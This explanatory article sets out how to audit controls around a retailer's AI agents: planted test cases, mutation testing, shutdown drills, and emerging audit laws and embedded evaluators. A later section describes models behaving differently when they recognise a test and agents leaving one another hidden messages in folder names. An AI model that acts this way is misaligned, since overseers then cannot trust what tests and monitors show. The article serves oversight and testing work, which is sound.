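| Rule B | The reviewing model flags made-up injury reports, and the rota names an officer for every hour | Officers opened six months of cases on time, including those that arrived at night |

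AS 2201 ranks the ways of testing a control from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, reading the documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough. At the refunds desk, an auditor could ask the supervisor whether employees look at the photographs, sit beside an employee for an hour, read a month of approvals, or decide 50 stored cases again.

It usually takes less evidence to show that a control has failed than to show that it works. The standard also allows an effective control to deviate occasionally. That suits Rule B, because its reviewing model will always miss some reports. But under Rule A, code compares two numbers, so a single unexplained breach points to a fault that will probably recur.

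### Walk every row of the table

The first test, which takes the least work, is what auditors call a walkthrough. The auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff, and questions the people who handle it at each important step.

For each row of the traceability table, someone who did not write it should pick a recent real case and follow it from the trigger to the effect. At each link, that person should ask to see the actual line of code, log entry, alert on the officer's phone, or button that takes a kettle off sale. If the officer's login cannot withdraw a product, the row is wrong, even if the officer has that right on the list of decision rights.

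The questions should go beyond the case being traced, since AS 2201 notes that this is how an auditor learns about other types of transaction. For example, an employee asked what happens to orders paid for with gift cards might say that the warehouse handles them, which would reveal a route to a refund that is missing from the table. Testing two rules this way takes a morning, so an operator with 80 rules should start with those whose failure would do the most harm.

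The walkthrough may uncover a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. Under AS 2201, the severity of a weakness depends on what could reasonably go wrong and how large the error could be, not on whether an error has occurred. The retailer should grade its faults the same way. If an officer cannot withdraw a kettle, that is a serious fault even if no kettle has needed withdrawing this year.

### Send planted cases through the live path

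A walkthrough examines each link separately, and links that look good separately can make a poor path. After the wording of the rule, the retailer's path has six links: check, record, alert, reviewer, decision and effect. If each works 95% of the time and their failures are independent, the share of cases that get all the way through is

0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

About one case in four fails somewhere, even though each team can truthfully report that its link works 95% of the time. To deliver 95% of cases, each link would have to work about 99.1% of the time. The share of cases that get through also depends on whether the failures coincide. If a single outage causes all of them, 95% of cases still get through, but if no two failures affect the same case, only 70% do. The retailer can find out which figure is closest only by testing the links together.

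A planted case is a made-up violation that the test team sends through the live path to see whether it reaches the right person in time. For example, a test customer might write one evening that her kettle's lid flew off, that her forearm stopped stinging after ten minutes under the tap, and that she has thrown the kettle away.

| Link | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| – | 21:14:00 | The message arrives |
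| Check | 21:14:09 | The reviewing model marks a probable injury |
| Record | 21:14:10 | The log stores the verdict and the product number |
| Alert | 21:14:12 | The officer on duty gets an alert |
| Alert, repeated | 21:44:12 | The second officer gets it |
| Reviewer | 21:52:30 | The second officer opens the case |
| Decision | 21:59:10 | The second officer decides to phone the customer and withdraw the kettle |

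The officer opened the case after 38 and a half minutes, which met Rule B's deadline, so a test that recorded only success or failure would count it as a success. But the times show that the first officer never responded. The rota may still list someone who left in the spring, in which case every evening alert uses up half of its allowed hour waiting for a response.

**Protecting customers.** For Rule A, the test team can place an order from a test account and pay with a card that the retailer owns. If an employee approves the $640 refund, the money returns to the retailer, so the test can continue through to the payment provider's ledger. For Rule B, the telephone number on the case should reach a member of the test team. After the officer records a decision, the system shows that the case was a test and stops, so that a good kettle stays on sale. Engineers can test the withdrawal itself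 on a listing that customers cannot see.

AESIA advises using deliberate errors only in a test environment, which is right for any case that could affect a real customer. A planted death threat should also be part of an announced exercise, because an officer who believed it would be right to call the police at once.

Planted cases also take up reviewers' time. With one safety officer and 219 alerts a day, adding two planted cases a day would raise the mean time to decision from 68 minutes to about 76. The test team should therefore send few of them, and none while urgent alerts are waiting. The planted cases will then provide little information about the busiest hours, when the path is most likely to fail, so the retailer has to judge those hours from the recorded times of real cases.

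The test team should keep its list of planted cases hidden from both the agent and the reviewers. The program that counts complaints by product needs the list so it can exclude those cases. Otherwise, a few made-up scalds could push a harmless kettle's complaint count over the weekly threshold. Staff should also remove planted cases from any examples they give the reviewing model.

If every planted case comes from a new account on a weekday morning, officers will soon recognise the pattern, and the test will measure how well they spot planted cases. Under AS 2201, auditors should vary the nature, timing and extent of their tests from year to year for a similar reason. To make the cases less predictable, the retailer can adapt old injury reports, use accounts with an ordinary order history, and choose the hour at random.

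The worse danger is that an officer mistakes a real burn report for a test. Officers should know that planted cases exist, and that they must treat every case as real until the system identifies it as a test. If the retailer sends two planted cases a week among about 140 real injury reports, an officer who guesses "test" will nearly always be wrong.

### How many planted cases are enough

Suppose the retailer sends 60 planted cases and all of them reach an officer in time. The path may still miss some cases. If it missed 5%, a run of 60 successes would happen by chance in 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, of such tests. The highest miss rate *m* that remains plausible at 95% confidence after *n* successes in a row is the solution of

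(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

For a quick estimate, divide 3 by the number of cases.

| Planted cases | Misses | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

At two planted cases a week, 60 cases take seven months and 299 take almost three years. But most of the path doesn't need a person, so engineers can test it in a copy of the system. In an afternoon, they can give the reviewing model 299 made-up messages and confirm that each verdict produces a record and an alert. The live cases then have to test only the live connections and the people, which the copy can't test.

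The calculation assumes that the planted cases resemble the real ones and vary as much. If an engineer writes one message about a scald and changes the name of the appliance 298 times, the retailer has tested little more than one case. The set should include messages from customers who never mention an injury, messages written on behalf of a neighbour, messages with spelling mistakes, and messages in every language the shop supports. It should also include harmless messages, such as one about a burnt saucepan, because a check that flagged everything would pass a test containing only injuries.

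The count starts again when the system changes. If the retailer replaces the reviewing model after 40 successes, those 40 came from tests with a model it no longer uses.

### Compare the logs with an independent source

Planted cases show how the path handles cases that enter it, but not how many real cases bypass it. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 13* mentions documents from independent sources as a form of audit evidence. For Rule A, the ledger kept by the retailer's payment provider is such a document. Comparing the ledger with the log, in both directions, would have exposed the warehouse's bulk script.

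For Rule B no such ledger exists, so someone has to read conversations that the reviewing model did not flag. Of the 20,000 conversations in a day, it flags about 200 and leaves about 19,800. If one of those is a missed injury report, a random sample of 1,000 will include it with a probability of

1,000 ÷ 19,800 ≈ 5%

At two minutes each, reading the sample takes 33 hours. If staff did this every day for a month, they would spend 1,000 hours and still have about a one-in-five chance of finding nothing.

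Sampling near the threshold is much more efficient. Suppose half the missed reports are among the 400 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. Staff who read those 400 would find the day's missed report half the time, for 13 hours' work. The retailer can check that assumption by looking at the scores of the planted messages that the model missed in the test copy. If most of them scored just below the threshold, reading the highest-scoring unflagged conversations will work. If they scored close to zero, the model does not recognise that kind of report at all, and the retailer should give it examples.

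If staff review only a sample of reports that score near the threshold, they can't tell how many the model misses overall. They should also review a small random sample of low-scoring reports and keep the two results separate.

### Remove a rule in a test copy

Tests can pass for months even if they would not detect a missing rule. To check for this, an engineer deletes Rule A from the payment code in a copy of the system and reruns all the tests. At least one should fail. Software engineers call this mutation testing.

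Suppose the retailer's only test has a made-up customer ask the agent for a $640 refund and confirms that no money leaves. The test may still pass even if the retailer deletes the rule from the payment code, because the agent's prompt also contains the limit and the agent never proposes the refund. To check the rule in the code, the retailer needs another test that sends a $640 refund directly to the payment code.

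Smaller changes can reveal subtler gaps.

| Change in the test copy | Test that should fail |
|---|---|
| Hold refunds of $500 as well as those above it | Propose exactly $500, which should go out |
| Ignore earlier refunds on the order | Propose two refunds of $300 |
| Let an agent use an approval twice | Propose an approved refund again |
| Send Rule B's alerts to an address that nobody reads | Report a scald and wait for someone to open the case |
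| Stop writing log entries for refunds that the gate allows | Match the day's payments with the log |

If an engineer makes ten such changes and the tests detect seven, faults like the other three could enter the live system without any test failing. The copy must have its own database and no key to the payment provider. The engineer should also delete it afterwards, since a forgotten copy of the payment code without Rule A is the kind of route the retailer is trying to find.

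### Have a second reviewer judge a sample blind

A case can reach the right employee on time and still get the wrong decision. The retailer can measure this by repeating the refunds desk's second review, hiding the first employee's reason as well as the decision. It should mix the sampled cases into the second reviewer's ordinary work, because people who know they are checking a colleague will probably take more care than the colleague did.

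The desk's review of 100 refunds can also give an estimate of how many bad refunds both employees approved. Suppose the head of finance investigates the 17 refunds that at least one employee refused and concludes that nine were bad: three that both refused, three that only the first refused and three that only the second refused.

Each employee therefore caught six. Of the six that the second caught, the first caught three, which suggests that the first employee catches about half of all bad refunds. If six is half the total, the total is

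6 × 6 ÷ 3 = 12

and three bad refunds got past both employees. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The method assumes that the two employees' mistakes are independent. In practice both will spot the obvious cases and both may miss a well-forged photograph, so 12 is probably too low. With only three refunds in common, it is also a rough figure.

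For Rule B, the second reviewer should concentrate on alerts that an officer closed as harmless. If an officer wrongly closes an injury report, the process stops for that customer, whereas mistaking a complaint for an injury only wastes a telephone call.

### Drill a shutdown outside office hours

NIST advises organisations to test their incident response plans as well as write them. The retailer should first test the decision to stop all the agents, because staff get the least practice at the rarest decisions. It should run this test while the people who wrote the plan are asleep.

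1. At three on a Sunday morning, the test team sends the engineer on call an alert that meets the written conditions for a shutdown. Only the head of engineering knows in advance.
2. The engineer answers, reads the case and decides. If the engineer telephones a manager for permission, the drill has already shown that the written authority isn't real.
3. The engineer stops the agents, and the test team notes the time of the last action by any of them. That time should come from the payment provider and the mail system, because a dashboard may show "stopped" while an agent is still working through a queue.
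4. The test team visits the shop as a customer, and checks that the telephone number appears and that someone answers it. It also sends a made-up injury report, since the reviewing model is supposed to keep running.
5. After ten minutes, the two department heads approve the restart.

Ten minutes affects about 140 conversations at the retailer's average rate, and fewer at night. That is a small disruption in exchange for learning that the chat agents stopped within a minute but the email agent continued for eleven.

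In one of the drills, the test team should disable the automatic stop, if there is one, and see whether the engineer notices and stops the agents by hand. OpenAI's staff faced that situation in September. Each drill tests only the people on duty that night, so if four engineers share the rota and the retailer holds two drills a year, it needs at least two years to test them all.

### What planted cases cannot show

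People plant only the violations they can imagine. The staff who wrote Rule B thought of scalds and burns, so they will plant those, and the path may handle all of them correctly but miss a customer whose new carpet gives her child a rash. OpenAI could have planted hundreds of suspicious logins in June without including a case where agents left one another messages in folder names.

The retailer can widen the set of planted cases by having someone outside the team write them and by adapting incidents from other companies. It can also give a tester a goal instead of a script, such as getting $2,000 out of the shop without an approval. OpenAI plans regular automated security testing of its research systems. None of these methods produces a complete list of problems, so a perfect score on planted cases covers only known ones.

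Some systems also behave differently when tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, among the main limits of tests on a finished model. A model that recognises a test may follow rules it would otherwise break. It may also take risks because it believes nothing is real, as may have happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations.

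If the agent thinks it is being tested, this can affect some links much more than others. The payment code compares 640 with 500 whatever the agent believes, so the test of Rule A's gate remains sound. A test of whether the agent asks about injuries is easier to distort, so the retailer can compare planted conversations with similar real ones. If the agent asks whether anyone was hurt in 58 of 60 planted conversations about faulty kettles (97%) but in only 70% of real ones, the planted cases overstate its performance. The agent may mention a test in its written reasoning, but it may also treat a conversation as a test without mentioning it.

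### When to test again, and what to watch

Test results describe the system as it was when tested. AS 2201 lists changes in key personnel and in the volume or nature of transactions among the factors that raise the risk associated with a control, and an AI system adds other factors.

| Change | What may break | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model, for the agent or the reviewing model | The new model misses reports that the old one caught | All the made-up messages in the test copy, then several live cases |
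| New prompt | The agent no longer asks a question that the check relies on | The test conversations |
| New tool | The agent has another way to pay a customer | The walkthrough and the comparison with the ledger |
| New wording of a rule | The prompt, the payment code and the reviewer's screen differ | Cases on each side of the new limit |
| New vendor | Alerts or log entries no longer arrive | A live case under each rule |
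| New rota or reporting line | Nobody on the night shift has the authority to decide | The shutdown drill |

The retailer rents its model, so the developer could change it without the retailer's approval. The contract should lock the version and require the developer to give notice before replacing it. The retailer should also repeat the tests every three months, even if nobody reports a change, because a change that seemed too minor to report could still break the path.

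Four measures can give early warning between tests. The first is coverage, calculated using a total from a source outside the check. A drop in coverage usually means that someone has added a new route that the check doesn't cover.

Time to decision is best reported using the slowest cases, since an average can hide a failure. If 19 customers wait ten minutes for an officer to open their case and one waits five hours, the mean wait is still under 25 minutes.

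The override rate is the share of the agent's proposals that reviewers refuse. A rise may mean the agent has got worse. A fall to almost zero may mean the agent has improved or that reviewers have stopped reading the proposals, and a blind second review can distinguish the two.

The count of unanswered alerts should include those that a second officer answered after the first did not. In the planted case above, the customer got a prompt response, but the first alert went unanswered. A month of such cases would show that the retailer is depending on its fallback every evening. Each measure needs an owner and a level at which the owner must investigate.

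### What outside auditors must test

An operator that tests itself has reasons to be lenient. In 2026, lawmakers and AI developers began arranging outside checks, mostly for the developers of the largest models.

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, such a company must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe material deviations, and give a "detailed assessment" of its internal controls,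 including whether it has appointed and empowered senior staff to implement them.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the bill as a move from documenting processes to demonstrating that they operate as intended. That is a fair reading of its purpose, though the audit provisions don't specify a test of the live path. They give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", which sounds more like reading documents than planting a test case overnight. But they require the audit to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and an auditor who borrowed from AS 2201 would test whether controls work and repeat some of them.

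What an auditor can test depends largely on what the company has promised. The Act requires the company to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the company commits to paging staff within 30 minutes of a severe alert, an auditor can time the page, but a promise of "suitable escalation" sets no deadline to check. The Act therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, and regulators should watch for this.

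In September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 together. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, while AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit from 1 January 2029 without registering. Covered audits examine the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law, so they aren't limited to the largest developers. AB 1405 does not itself require any company to have an audit.

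The auditor's report must describe whether the company has "implemented and adhered to" its own safety standards and protocols within the scope of the audit. An auditor can hardly establish adherence without evidence that the protocols were in operation, so this wording comes closer to covering the live path than the Illinois wording does, though neither prescribes a method. The report must also disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. A reader could then tell an alert system that passed a test from one that the auditor never saw working. Auditors must not assess controls they designed.

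In September 2026 Anthropic voluntarily committed to embed outside evaluators in the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive promised the same. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* relays a TechCrunch report that the researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications, but it can ask for removals in narrow categories such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

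OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

This kind of access could let an evaluator with a laptop and a desk at the company test the live path, for example by timing an alert or watching a shutdown drill. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, including whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Apollo has an interest in this argument, because it has since become one of OpenAI's four assessors and offers a monitoring product, but OpenAI's unmonitored tests in July support the argument. The access doesn't oblige the evaluator to check the live path. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI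 and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate. It adds that Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

The general standards apply to a much wider range of operators but require less. NIST's voluntary playbook suggests that operators test incident response plans, regularly review whether their risk processes work, name the people responsible for that review, and include systems from other companies. It does not specify what counts as a pass, and NIST is revising the framework behind it. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires internal audits at planned intervals to check whether the management system is effectively implemented and maintained. An auditor could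 meet that requirement using interviews and documents, without sending a test alert.

The retailer did not train its model, so the Illinois audit will never cover its refunds or kettles. It can still write the missing test into a contract with an outside auditor. The auditor could prepare ten planted cases, show them only to the person at the retailer responsible for preventing harm to customers, and send them over six months at times the auditor chooses. The auditor would then report how many reached a person with the authority to decide, and how long each one took.
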